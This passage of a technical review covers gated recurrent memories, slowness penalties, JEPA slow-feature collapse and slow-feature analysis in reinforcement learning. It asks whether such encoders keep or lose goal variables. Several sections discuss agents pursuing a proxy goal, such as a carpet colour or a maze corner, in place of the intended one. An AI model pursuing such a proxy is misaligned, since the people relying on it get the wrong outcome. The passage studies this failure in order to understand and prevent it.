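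A penalty on the number of changes has the opposite effect. One jump of 10 incurs a penalty of 1, compared with 10 for ten steps of 1, so the total penalty is lowest when the variable stays put and then moves all the way at once. The underlying assumption is that hidden facts stay constant for long periods and occasionally change completely. That seems more accurate for goals, since an instruction to fetch the red box instead of the blue one changes the goal all at once.

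Penalising each change still delays updating. In the two-goal example, the most probable history of the goal is penalised by log((1 − h)/h) for each switch, and each contrary observation adds log 4 = 1.39 in favour of switching. With h = 0.1 the penalty is 2.2, so two contrary observations outweigh it. With h = 0.001 it is 6.9, so five are needed. The inferred goal changes late but all at once, whereas the smoother's estimate starts moving immediately and reaches the new goal late.

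*Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (Gumbsch, Butz and Martius, 2021) introduces GateL0RD, a recurrent network trained with such a penalty and named after the L0 norm, which counts the non-zero entries in a list of numbers. One part of the network proposes a new value for each latent, and another computes a gate that determines how far the latent moves towards it. This is the same update as the smoother's, except that *a* now depends on the situation and can be exactly zero. In LSTMs and GRUs, the standard gated networks, the gates never close completely, so a little information leaks in and out at every step. During training, GateL0RD incurs a fixed penalty for every gate that opens, however far it opens.

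In one test by Gumbsch and colleagues, an agent moves around a room until it reaches a computer. From then on, its actions also move a robot in another room. The observations give both positions but not whether the agent controls the robot, so a network predicting what happens next has to remember whether the agent has reached the computer. In the training data, the agent's movements always grew larger during an episode, which was an accident of how the data were made. Gumbsch and colleagues tested the networks on similar data and on data without this pattern. Along with LSTMs and GRUs, they tried a simple recurrent network without gates (Elman) and one that updates groups of latents at fixed intervals (Clockwork).

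| Network | Prediction error with the training pattern | Prediction error without it |
|---|---|---|
| GateL0RD | 0.00015 | 0.0011 |
| LSTM | 0.00018 | 0.0173 |
| GRU | 0.00030 | 0.0118 |
| Elman | 0.00064 | 0.0062 |
| Clockwork | 0.00056 | 0.0331 |

All the networks did well on familiar data, but on new data without the pattern, GateL0RD's error rose about sevenfold and the LSTM's nearly a hundredfold. GateL0RD opened a gate at 97.8% of the steps where the agent gained control of the robot and at 8.9% of other steps. It was therefore stable between changes and quick to respond to them, which is desirable in a goal variable. The Clockwork network had the largest error on the new data, which suggests that updating slowly on a fixed schedule works less well than staying stable until something changes.

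Gumbsch and colleagues also tested versions that penalized the size of the gates' activity, either its absolute value or its square, instead of each opening. These versions predicted familiar data even better than GateL0RD but failed on the new data much as the LSTM and GRU did. This fits the argument for penalizing the number of changes, but it isn't a clean comparison with a quadratic slowness penalty, because the penalties applied to the gates rather than to the movement of the latents. These versions also used the standard gates, which never fully close.

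The size of the penalty also mattered. In another test, the networks saw the first two positions of a billiard ball and predicted the next 50, which requires remembering the ball's velocity until it hits a cushion. A penalty of 0.001 per gate opening gave the lowest error, and 0.1 made the predictions worse. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained the networks on varied recordings of a robot arm, whose hidden velocities change continuously. There, GateL0RD with the penalty did slightly worse than the other networks, but without it did slightly better. They conclude that the penalty is counterproductive when the hidden state changes continuously.

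Gumbsch and colleagues came closest to testing a slow goal variable in a grid world. An agent sees a green key or ball in one room, walks down a corridor, and must then turn towards the matching object. The first object determines where the agent should go, so it has to remember this goal as it walks. Gumbsch and colleagues replaced the LSTM in an existing reinforcement learning agent with GateL0RD. The new agent matched or beat the old one's success rate on this and five other tasks, and generally learned faster. When they moved both agents to a larger version of the corridor task without further training, the one with GateL0RD succeeded more often.

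This is good evidence that sparse memory helps an agent hold a goal for longer than training required. The experiment doesn't test how readily the agent abandons a goal, because the green object never changes once the agent has seen it. The robot experiment shows that the gates can respond promptly to a change in the world, but its training data contained many such changes.

### When delay is the right response

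Some delay is correct, because an agent should hold on to old evidence for about as long as it stays relevant. In the two-goal example, if the goal actually switches with probability 0.1 per step, the chance that it is the same now as ten steps ago is only 55%. If it switches with probability 0.001, the chance is 99%. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019) makes the same point about a listening task: when switches are frequent, even informative sounds soon lose their relevance.

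For the smoother, one can work out exactly what a mismatch costs. Suppose the right value drifts as a random walk, and let q be the variance of its drift per step divided by the noise variance of a reading. The smoother's average squared error, in units of the noise variance, is

((1 − a)²q + a²) / (a(2 − a))

This is smallest when a²/(1 − a) = q. A memory with a = 0.5 is therefore ideal when q = 1/2, and one with a = 0.05 is ideal when q = 1/380.

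| | Fast-changing world (q = 1/2) | Slow-changing world (q = 1/380) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory (a = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast memory (a = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Slow memory (a = 0.05) | 4.65 | 0.05 |

Each memory does best in the world that suits it, but using the slow memory in the fast world is the worse mistake. There it does more than four times worse than no memory at all, while the fast memory in the slow world still does three times better than no memory. If the world changed faster still, the slow memory's error would grow without limit, whereas the fast memory's error would never fall below a third however slow the world became. On this measure, when the rate of change is unknown, updating too quickly is safer than updating too slowly. The measure leaves out the harm done by abandoning half-finished tasks, which would favor slower updating.

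An agent could instead learn the switching rate as it goes. Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments*, derived an ideal observer that estimates both the current true state and how often it switches. If the observer initially treats all rates as equally likely and could count the switches exactly, its average estimate after m opportunities for a switch and k actual switches would be (k + 1)/(m + 2). After 1,000 steps without a switch, this is about 0.001. Suppose the environment then changes, and the goal switches 10 times in the next 100 steps. The estimate rises only to 11/1,102, or about 0.01, a tenth of the current rate. Because the observer treats the rate as constant, a long quiet period makes it slow to recognise both individual changes and an increase in their frequency.

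Distribution shift can easily break the match. If the lamp in the training room never changes during an episode, the rate of change that best fits the training data is zero, and the agent is right to ignore a second flash of light. Training would not penalize it for doing so. In deployment, where someone might change the lamp halfway through, an agent with the same memory would go to the wrong door.

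With gated memories, the problem could persist after the training that caused it. Gumbsch and colleagues observed that even without a penalty for opening gates, some of GateL0RD's gates closed during training and stayed shut if opening them didn't reduce the error. A closed gate has a gradient of zero, so the prediction error can't train it to open. They regard this as an advantage when sparse updates are useful, and in their experiments it probably was. But if the gate controls updates to a goal that never changed in training, it might be hard to reopen through later training on changing goals. An obvious precaution is to change the goal during some training episodes from the start, about as often as it is expected to change in use.

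## Experiments on whether slow encoders keep the variables that matter

An agent's memory can hold a goal only if its encoder passes it on. Whether a slow encoder passes it on depends on what else in the scene changes slowly. Researchers have tested this in trained networks, mostly *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs).

A JEPA learns from recorded sequences of observations, usually with the agent's actions. An encoder turns each observation into latents, and a predictor network uses the current latents and the action to predict the next latents. Because the JEPA predicts latents, its encoder can leave out whatever is hard to predict. Many other models predict the next image, so they have to account for details such as individual leaves and shadows.

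A latent that never changes is the easiest to predict, so JEPAs, like SFA, need protection against collapse to a constant. With that protection, the easiest latent to predict is one that stays the same throughout an episode and differs between episodes.

### A dot on a noisy background

Sobal and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate the problem, in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They made 1 million 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square, where each action is the dot's next displacement. They put either random pixels or photographs behind the dot. The background changed at every frame in some datasets and only between videos in others. After training the network, they froze it and trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the latents.

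The probe recovered the dot's position well when the background changed at every frame but failed when the background was fixed, even though Sobal and colleagues tried 100 training configurations for each type and level of noise. The images did contain the information, because a model trained to reconstruct them captured the dot's position as long as the noise was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

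They also proved that an encoder can reach zero loss without representing the dot at all. Suppose it simply copies some of the fixed noise values, s, from the background. One of their two JEPAs has a loss with three terms:

- **Prediction error.** The noise is the same in the next frame, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged is always right. The error is ‖s − s‖² = 0.
- **Variance.** This term is max(0, γ − σ) for a latent with standard deviation σ across videos, where γ is a chosen minimum. The noise differs between videos, so the term is zero if the noise is strong enough.
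- **Covariance.** This term penalises correlation between latents. The noise values are independent of one another, so it is also zero.

These latents are ideal slow features.

### Noise that changes slowly

Real backgrounds often fall somewhere between these extremes. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, varied how long the noise lasted. Measured from its average, the noise at each pixel followed

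η(t) = αη(t−1) + √(1 − α²) ξ(t)

where ξ is fresh noise. The noise persists for roughly τ = −1/ln α frames. With α = 0 it is new at every frame, with α = 0.94 it lasts about 16 frames, and with α = 1 it never changes.

The failure recurred on the moving dot, and then on real videos of a swinging pendulum with a quite different network. With the pendulum's latents limited to two numbers, clean videos produced a ring, and position around the ring matched the pendulum's angle. The ring stayed intact under noise that changed at every frame, but noise that stayed the same across frames broke it into clusters belonging to particular videos.

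On the dot videos, the error grew steadily as the noise became more persistent, and approached the level of random guessing once the noise outlasted the video. Longer videos didn't help, because the fixed noise still identified each video.

Both networks used a contrastive loss. The standard method takes the negative examples, which a predicted latent should not resemble, from other videos. Suppose the latents encode only noise that stays fixed within each video, so that their similarity score is 10 within a video and 0 between videos. With 255 negatives from other videos, the loss is log(1 + 255e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.01, which is close to the minimum of 0. Random guessing gives a loss of about 5.5.

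Gulati and Nemenman instead took the negatives from other moments in the same video. All the scores in the example are then 10, so with 16 negatives the loss is log 17 = 2.8, the same as guessing. To do better, the encoder has to represent something that changes during the video. With this change, the error under fixed noise closely followed that of a network trained directly on the correct answers, for both the dot and the pendulum, and the pendulum's ring reappeared.

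The remaining weakness appears when the noise lasts about as long as the video, because such noise persists enough to help prediction but changes enough to distinguish one moment from another. For the 17-frame dot videos, the error peaked when τ was about 17, but the peak was small unless the noise was strong. Longer videos reduced this error, roughly as a power law, but never removed it. Each video must also show a wide range of the system's states. But if a video covers more than one full swing of a pendulum, the loss may push apart latents for identical positions.

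For an agent, the repair has the same drawback as the similar remedy in Sokoban, which discarded the target squares along with the walls. A lamp that indicated the rewarded door for a whole episode would be no more useful to the encoder than a stain on the wall, because neither would change during the episode.

### Collapse that ordinary checks miss

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings in which the scene, lighting and objects change between episodes. They say *slow-feature collapse* occurs when the latents depend only on the background, meaning whatever is constant within an episode but differs between episodes. They measure it by the share of the latents' variance that lies within episodes, which is 0 when the collapse is complete.

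Sobal and colleagues' proof covers one kind of noise and two particular losses. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that no penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of the latents can rule out slow-feature collapse. If backgrounds vary continuously, one can assign a latent to each background so that the latents as a whole have any desired distribution. They can have unit variance, be uncorrelated, or follow a perfect bell curve and still never change within an episode, so the predictor only has to return its input.

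A second result is a theorem that the training objective's prediction error can't be lower than the variance that unpredictable events add to the next latent. This minimum is zero for the background, but positive for a robot arm if, say, contact with objects has uncertain results. An arm that moves exactly as commanded can also be predicted perfectly, so the theorem doesn't always give the background a lower minimum. In practice, training did favour the background in one experiment, where the model's predictions eventually became almost independent of the robot's actions in all 15 runs.

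Zhang and colleagues also measured the latents' effective rank, a common test for collapse that estimates how many independent directions they vary in. With a penalty that pushed the latents towards a bell curve, the rank stayed high, but the resulting plans were hardly better than leaving the arm still. The latents varied mainly from one scene to another, as in the world action models mentioned earlier.

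The failure depends on the data. In DROID, about 75% of the latents' variance was between episodes, compared with 28% in a simulated block-moving task where the scene barely changed. Zhang and colleagues' models needed no repair in simulations with a fixed camera and background.

A preference for slow features even helped in some of these simulations. Zhang and colleagues stacked several JEPAs, with each level predicting further ahead than the one below. In a maze, the higher levels kept the position of a four-legged robot but lost the pose of its legs. In another task, they kept the position of the controlled agent but lost the position of a distractor that sometimes teleported. This separation of slow from fast features was weak or absent when the fastest and slowest features changed at similar rates.

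### Why video alone may not be enough

An encoder with enough capacity could keep both the background and the agent. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) analyses the resources this requires. It divides the world into an *endogenous* state, which the agent's actions can affect, and an *exogenous* state, which changes independently of the agent and doesn't matter for its task. For someone walking beside a pond, their position on the path is endogenous and the ducks are exogenous.

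One contrastive method provably separates situations that differ only in their exogenous state. The proof uses a case where the noise, such as the background, never changes. If two observations show the agent in the same place against different backgrounds, they can't have followed from the same earlier observation, so the method has to treat them as different. With ten places and 1,000 backgrounds, it would create 10,000 categories when the agent needs only ten.

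*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) showed that videos sometimes lack the information needed to choose which variables a compact encoder should keep. The proof can be pictured as a row of on-off switches. The agent controls one switch, and the others flip by themselves with probability 1/3. Whoever made the recordings happened to flip the controlled switch with the same probability, so the videos look the same whichever switch the agent controls.

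Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so an encoder with at most 512 categories must merge some of them. Misra and colleagues' theorem implies that, for at least one choice of controlled switch, any policy that sees only such an encoder's output will fall more than 0.025 short of the best possible reward of 1. More video or more practice at the task doesn't help. The shortfall is modest, but the number of categories needed to avoid it roughly doubles with every added switch.

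This is a worst case. They proved that contrastive learning and predicting future frames can both recover the right state when the only noise is independent from frame to frame, under some assumptions about the data. They also trained agents to reach a key in a grid while ten coloured diamonds drifted over the image along predictable paths. Agents with a frozen contrastive encoder failed completely. Agents whose encoder had learned to predict future images still had some success, but much less than without the diamonds. An encoder trained to predict the agent's actions gave the best results.

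### Recovering the action

Zhang and colleagues also used action prediction to repair their model. They added an *inverse-dynamics* loss, which trains a small network to predict the robot's action from the latents before and after it. If the latents are the same at both times, they contain no information about the action beyond what the scene reveals. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when actions have unit variance and can't be guessed from the scene, a completely collapsed encoder has an inverse-dynamics error of at least 1. In one comparison they gave this loss a weight of 50, so such a collapse would add at least 50 to the training loss.

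A planning score of 0% means the plan did no better than leaving the arm still, and 100% means it matched the expert's path. With the inverse-dynamics loss, the model scored about 31%. Without it, the best comparable runs peaked at about 8%, and the score later fell to −81%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the latents for changing, the reverse of a slowness penalty. This kept the predictions sensitive to the robot's actions, but the best of these runs finished at about 2%. The reward applied to any change, including unpredictable movement that was useless for planning.

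Inverse dynamics trains the encoder to keep information about what the agent's actions affect, but doesn't train it to keep anything else. Sobal and colleagues showed this with videos of several dots. The agent moved one of the dots, and another stayed still during each video but changed position between videos. The table gives the average error in each dot's position, in a square with sides of length 1.

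| Training method | Error for the controlled dot | Error for the stationary dot |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with variance and covariance terms | 0.277 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.289 |

If the agent's task were to move its dot onto the stationary one, the JEPAs would keep the destination but lose most of the information about the agent. Inverse dynamics would keep only the agent. Reconstruction kept both dots, although it works poorly when the background is very bright.

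*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the video game Pong, where the agent controls two bats, the ball moves quickly and the score changes slowly. Its error measure is 0 when the probe recovers a variable perfectly and about 1 when the probe does no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
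| Standard JEPA | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The standard JEPA kept only information about the score, and the inverse dynamics encoder kept only information about the bats. Neither encoder would be much use for playing Pong, which requires knowing where the ball is. Tuning the standard JEPA recovered the information about the bats and most of the information about the ball, but similar tuning hardly helped in a golf game.

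MotionJEPA uses a separate network to encode the difference between two successive frames, and it trains the main encoder so that its latents can predict this encoding. Another loss term encourages the main encoder to keep slow features. The method needs no action labels, but it rewards the encoder for representing any visible motion, relevant or not.

An encoder trained to recover single actions can also merge states that the agent needs to distinguish. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives an example with six states in a circle, where one action moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Suppose the encoder gives opposite states the same latent, so that 1 matches 4, 2 matches 5 and 3 matches 6. The three resulting latents still form a circle, and any two consecutive latents determine which action was taken. The inverse-dynamics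 error is therefore zero, but an agent rewarded only in state 1 could not tell it from state 4.

Efroni and colleagues address this by predicting the whole sequence of actions that led to an observation. They proved that when the endogenous state's dynamics are nearly deterministic, this method recovers that state, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of exogenous states. But no sequence of actions affects a lamp that the agent can't switch, so the method would discard it too. Their definition assumes that exogenous features don't matter for the task, which is false when the lamp indicates the goal.

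*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to separate the latents into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and keeps both. A policy could then learn from reward which uncontrollable features matter.

### From a missing variable to a wrong goal

Most of these experiments measure whether a probe can recover a variable from the latents. Some also test planning or reward, but none tests whether the agent pursues the intended goal or a proxy when the two conflict. Finding the right variable in the latents would not answer that question, since the maze agent encoded the cheese and still went to the corner. A missing variable is more informative because it limits what any later policy can do.

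Suppose a guide walks towards one of two doors, and the reward is behind the door the guide chooses. The carpet's colour is fixed during each episode and, in training, always indicates the same door as the guide. An encoder trained for slowness encodes the carpet's colour but not the guide's movement, just as the JEPAs failed to encode the moving dot. The policy then receives latents z that depend only on the carpet's colour.

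If two situations have the same carpet but the guide walks to different doors, both produce the same z, so the policy must choose each door with the same probability in both. It therefore can't reliably follow the guide. No later policy that uses only those latents can pursue the intended goal instead of the proxy, whatever reward it receives.

This can't be detected from the training reward, because following the carpet earns full reward. If the carpet later matches the guide in a fraction q of episodes, and the two doors are equally likely for each colour in training and afterwards, the highest possible success rate is the larger of q and 1 − q. With q = 0.5, every policy succeeds half the time. With q = 0.1, further training could raise the agent's success from 10% to 90% by teaching it to choose the door that the carpet *doesn't* indicate, but its choice would still depend on the carpet.

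The goals at risk depend on the method. Plain slowness is most likely to lose a goal that moves, such as a person to follow. Inverse dynamics and negatives from the same video are more likely to lose a goal that stays still and that the agent can't affect, such as the lamp.

The argument requires the encoder to stay frozen and the policy to have no other source of information. If training on reward can also change the encoder, it may learn to represent the guide again. An agent with a memory could try one door, find nothing and go to the other. The argument also requires the information to be absent, which a failed linear probe doesn't prove, since a policy network might extract something the probe can't. Karmann and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of absence because they used more powerful, nonlinear probes. Those probes located the ball fairly well from an untrained encoder but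 not from the standard JEPA after training, so training had removed information about the ball.

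## Experiments on learning rewards from slow features

Even when a slow encoder keeps the variables an agent needs, the agent still has to learn from reward what to do with them. Researchers have tested how well reinforcement learning agents learn when given slow features. The results depend heavily on whether the encoder has finished training before the agent starts pursuing reward.

### Why a few slow features can represent value

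Many agents learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. If R(s) is the reward in state s, the value of the current state s₀ is the average of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

over the states that might follow. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The simplest agents estimate value as a weighted sum of features, so they only have to learn the weights.

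Slow features suit this task because value adds up rewards over many steps, and slow features are still similar many steps later. Suppose the reward equals some feature y, whose expected value at the next step is always r times its current value. The expected reward t steps from now is then rᵗy, and the value is

y(1 + γr + γ²r² + …) = y / (1 − γr)

With γ = 0.95, this multiplies a feature like the wall colour in the earlier example (r = 0.99) by 16.8, position (r = 0.9) by 6.9 and pixel noise (r = 0) by 1. If the reward depended equally on all three, colour would account for 85% of the variance in value, position for 14% and noise for 0.3%, so an encoder could drop the noise and lose almost no information about value.

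In *Construction of Approximation Spaces for Reinforcement Learning*, Böhmer, Grünewälder and colleagues (2013) derived the same multiplier for SFA features for the case where the agent makes every transition as often as its reverse. But the multiplier only amplifies what the reward already depends on, so it can't help an encoder that keeps only the wall colour when the reward depends on position.

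### Slow features of a Markov chain

An agent with a fixed policy moving between a finite number of states forms a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the current one. In their 2025 study of such chains, Schüler and colleagues write the SFA objective as

Σ μᵤPᵤᵥ(g(u) − g(v))²

where μᵤ is the share of time the agent spends in state u, Pᵤᵥ is the probability that it goes from u to v, and the sum covers all pairs of states. Each pair of states therefore counts in proportion to how often the agent moves between them.

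The solution is the same as that of *Laplacian eigenmaps*, a standard method for giving coordinates to the nodes of a network so that strongly connected nodes are close together. Here the nodes are states, and the strength of a connection is the average frequency of the transitions in its two directions. If M is the matrix of these strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of the visit shares μ, the slow features are the solutions y of

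(D − M)y = λDy

with the smallest values of λ, apart from the constant one. D − M is called the graph Laplacian.

Reinforcement learning researchers had already used closely related features, called *proto-value functions*, to approximate value functions. The main difference is that proto-value functions depend only on which transitions are possible, whereas SFA features depend on how often each transition happens. Proto-value functions are therefore much less sensitive to the agent's behavior.

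Both methods measure the distance between two states by comparing where an agent ends up after starting from each. Two spots on opposite sides of a thin wall are close on a map, but agents starting from them will usually end up in different places, so the two spots can have very different features and values.

Neither method needs information about the reward. Böhmer and colleagues proved that SFA minimises an upper bound on the average error in value across all possible rewards in an environment, if reward is equally likely to be anywhere. The result assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did during data collection.

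Features learned without reward don't commit the agent to any goal, which matters for entrenchment. The goal is in the weights learned on top of the features, so a new reward may require only new weights. In *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis*, Böhmer (2012) trained an encoder on video from a robot moving at random around a small walled area. The same encoder could then be used for different goals. The robot learned to drive to unmarked goal areas and succeeded in about 80% of test trials. However, Böhmer notes that the encoder would not work in any other environment.

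### Encoders finished before the reward arrives

Legenstein, Wilbert and Wiskott (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams*, tested this two-stage approach on 155-by-155-pixel images (24,025 numbers each) of a simulated fish tank. They first trained a four-layer SFA network while everything in the tank drifted at random, then froze it and trained a small network to steer the fish using only the SFA network's slowest outputs. One task was modelled on the Morris water maze, in which rats search for a platform hidden under milky water, so the target was invisible and always in the same place. With 16 slow features, the agent found a near-optimal strategy in about 40 episodes.

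In a harder task, the tank contained a cross and a disk. One type of fish had to reach the cross and the other the disk, so the fish's appearance indicated the goal, much as the lamp did earlier. Using 32 slow features, the agent learned about as well as one given the exact positions, angle and fish type. With 16 features, it did considerably worse. When Legenstein and colleagues replaced SFA with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, the agent hardly learned at all.

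These conditions were favourable. While the encoder was training, the fish changed type with a probability of only 0.002 per step, so fish type, scaled to unit variance, had a mean squared change of about 0.008. This was less than half that of the wall colour in the earlier example. The scene also contained nothing slow that was irrelevant to the task.

Some experiments don't require the encoder to preserve the goal. In *Slowness-based neural visuomotor control with an Intrinsically motivated Continuous Actor-Critic*, Hafez, Kerzel and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach random targets using 16 slow features. Their best agent succeeded in all of the last 200 episodes, even when it was rewarded only for reaching the target. But the target didn't appear in the images, and the agent received the target's coordinates separately, so the slow features had to represent only the arm.

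*Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (2024) compared encoders in first-person 3D environments where the agent has to find a red cube. The SFA encoder was trained on 80,000 images that a randomly moving agent collected with the cube removed from the environment, and then frozen. The other encoders included PCA trained on the same images and a standard convolutional network trained on the reward. The table gives the average number of steps per episode, so lower is better.

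| Encoder | Star maze, cube always in one arm | Star maze, cube placed at random | Two identical rooms | Four coloured rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFA | 69 | 147 | 277 | 232 |
| Convolutional network | 415 | 309 | 266 | 187 |
| PCA | 773 | 1,005 | 179 | 222 |
| Random movement | 1,134 | 1,073 | 300 | 231 |
| Best route, with a map | 36 | 16 | 76 | 53 |

SFA was far better in the star mazes, where its features gave the agent's location and heading. A second convolutional network, structured like the SFA encoder, also did much worse than SFA there, which suggests that the advantage came from slowness rather than structure. Each condition had only five agents, and their results varied widely, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

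In the two identical rooms, the SFA encoder gave matching views the same features, so the agent often walked the wrong way. In the coloured rooms, the agent did no better than one moving at random. The best SFA agent there didn't react to the cube even when it was in view, whereas the best convolutional agent walked straight to it.

The encoder was trained without the cube, so nothing in its training ensured that it would represent it. Some information about the cube must still have reached the agent in the random star maze, since the agent circled the central room until the cube came into view and then went to it. In the coloured rooms, this information was either missing or too hard to use. Freezing an encoder before the agent has encountered its goal risks leaving the agent without usable information about that goal.

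### Transfer to a changed task

Slow features can also help an agent reuse what it learned in an earlier task. In *High-level Features for Resource Economy and Fast Learning in Skill Transfer*, Ahmetoglu, Ugur and colleagues (2022) trained a network to move a simulated robot arm to a marker while avoiding a rectangular obstacle. They applied SFA to the activity of the network's 512-unit last hidden layer and kept the 100 slowest features. A new network then received these features as extra input while learning to avoid either an L-shaped obstacle or two rectangular ones.

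The researchers tested the new networks on unseen arrangements of the objects. With the L-shaped obstacle, the 100 slow features worked better than all 512 original units when training used 25, 100 or 200 arrangements (p = 0.0008, 0.022 and 0.041), but the difference was not significant with 50 (p = 0.082). With two rectangles, the slow features were significantly better at 50 and 200 arrangements.

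Slow features therefore helped the agent learn under one kind of distribution shift. But the goal was the same in both tasks, and the new network trained on reward throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether slow features would keep an agent pursuing the right goal without retraining.

The features also represented the arm better than the goal. The table shows the strongest correlation between each quantity and any single unit or feature.

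| Quantity | Original units | Slow features |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the first joint | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Distance to the obstacle | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Several slow features together might still encode the distance to the goal. Ahmetoglu and colleagues found that information about the goal's relative position was spread over many of them, but SFA didn't make this information easier to find, even though the original network had been trained to reach the goal.

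### Training slowness and reward together

In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Feature Extraction* (2019), Hakenes and Glasmachers trained agents for slowness and reward at the same time on five tasks based on the video game Doom. The first layers of each network fed two branches, one that estimated value and one that produced 16 outputs trained to change slowly. The slow outputs did not feed into the value estimate, so the slowness objective could affect behaviour only through the shared layers. They compared average rewards over 15 runs with those of an agent trained on reward alone.

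| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of the slowness objective |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Move sideways and shoot a stationary enemy | Better |
| Defend the Center | Turn on the spot and shoot approaching enemies | No benefit |
| Health Gathering | Move around a room collecting health packs | Significantly worse |
| Health Gathering Supreme | Do the same in a maze that also contains poison | Worse |
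| My Way Home | Find a vest in a maze of rooms | No real improvement |

Schüler and colleagues describe these results as insignificant at best and detrimental at worst. That leaves out the gain in the simplest task, but the results were poor overall. The slowness loss fell substantially, so the network did learn slow features, and a failure of the slowness training doesn't explain the poor results. Nor does interference from just any additional objective, since training the same layers to help reconstruct the image improved performance in Health Gathering Supreme.

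Hakenes and Glasmachers point out that their network was much shallower than those used in earlier work on this form of SFA. The slowness objective may also have trained the shared layers to discard information about health packs, which move quickly across the screen as the agent turns. Schüler and colleagues investigated a third explanation, that an agent pursuing a goal produces different slow features from one moving at random.

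### How pursuing a goal flattens the features

The first experiment uses a line of 200 states. At each step, the agent moves right with probability θ and left otherwise, and stays put if it tries to move past either end. With θ = 0.5, it spends equal time in every state, and the slow features are smooth waves of equal height along the whole line. With θ = 0.48, the features become almost flat at the left end and very large at the right.

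A small bias has such a large effect because it compounds. The agent visits each state only 92% (0.48/0.52) as often as the one to its left. It therefore spends about 80% of its time in the first 20 states and visits the leftmost state about 8 million times as often as the rightmost.

SFA's unit-variance constraint is an average over time, so each state counts in proportion to its visits:

Σ μᵢyᵢ² = 1

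No term can exceed 1, so the magnitude of the feature's value in state i is at most 1/√μᵢ. This limit is about 14 in every state when θ = 0.5, but varies enormously across states when θ = 0.48.

| State, counting from 0 at the left | Share of visits | Largest possible feature value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.14% | 27 |
| 100 | 0.0026% | 197 |
| 199 | 0.00000093% | about 10,400 |

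The limit alone doesn't prove that the features will be flat where visits are frequent, but the slowness objective also favors this because it weights each change by how often it happens. A sharp change in a feature between two states is barely penalized if the agent rarely moves between them. Schüler and colleagues give no general proof, but they found the effect in all their experiments.

An agent that pursues a goal spends most of its time near that goal, so its slow features are flattest there, which is also where the value function peaks. If a whole feature were multiplied by a constant, the agent could compensate by adjusting the feature's weight. But changing the weight can't make the feature steeper near the goal without also making it steeper everywhere else.

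To measure this effect, Schüler and colleagues put a reward at different positions on the line, calculated the value function of the best policy with γ = 0.95, and fitted it with a weighted sum of the slowest features. They varied the probability that the agent moved away from the reward. Features from goal-directed behaviour gave a worse fit than those from uniform behaviour, especially when few features were used. Features from goal-averse behaviour, where the agent tends to move away from the reward, gave a better fit because they were largest near the reward. A two-dimensional grid produced the same pattern, though less strongly.

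They tested three corrections:

- **Change the behaviour.** A Boltzmann policy chooses better actions more often, but is only decisive when the difference in value is large. The agent heads for the goal when it is close and moves more randomly elsewhere, which spreads out its visits. This reduced the harm from goal-directed behaviour.
- **Reweight the transitions.** Dividing each transition's contribution by its probability stops common moves from dominating. This barely changed the features and never gave the best result.
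- **Rescale the features.** Multiplying the features in each state by √μ shrinks them where visits are rare. On the line, this always improved features from goal-directed behaviour and mostly harmed those from goal-averse behaviour. It requires an estimate of how often the agent visits each state.

Combining a Boltzmann policy with rescaling gave the best fit in almost all cases. On the grid, rescaling without the Boltzmann policy had little effect and was often slightly harmful.

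Böhmer and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity in a task where an agent crosses a square while avoiding puddles. They compared slow features calculated for two patterns of visits that differed only at the edges of the square. The features for uniform visits produced clearly better policies.

Schüler and colleagues' analysis is idealised. It uses the true values, which a real agent has to estimate from reward. It assumes infinite data, a linear fit and the best possible slow features, which an actual encoder might not be able to compute. A deep network on top of the features might also undo some of the flattening. The analysis plausibly explains the results in Doom, but nobody has shown that this explanation is correct.

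### When the reward moves

An encoder trained on random exploration and then frozen represents the places the agent explored in roughly even detail, but one that keeps learning slow features while the agent pursues a goal gradually loses detail around that goal. Good results with frozen slow features are therefore weak evidence that a slowness penalty would help during training on reward.

The flattening might even work against entrenchment. Suppose the reward on the 200-state line is at the left end, and the agent's features come from behaviour with θ = 0.48. If the reward moves to the right end, the same behaviour becomes goal-averse. Based on Schüler and colleagues' results, the existing features should then fit the new value function better than they fitted the old one.

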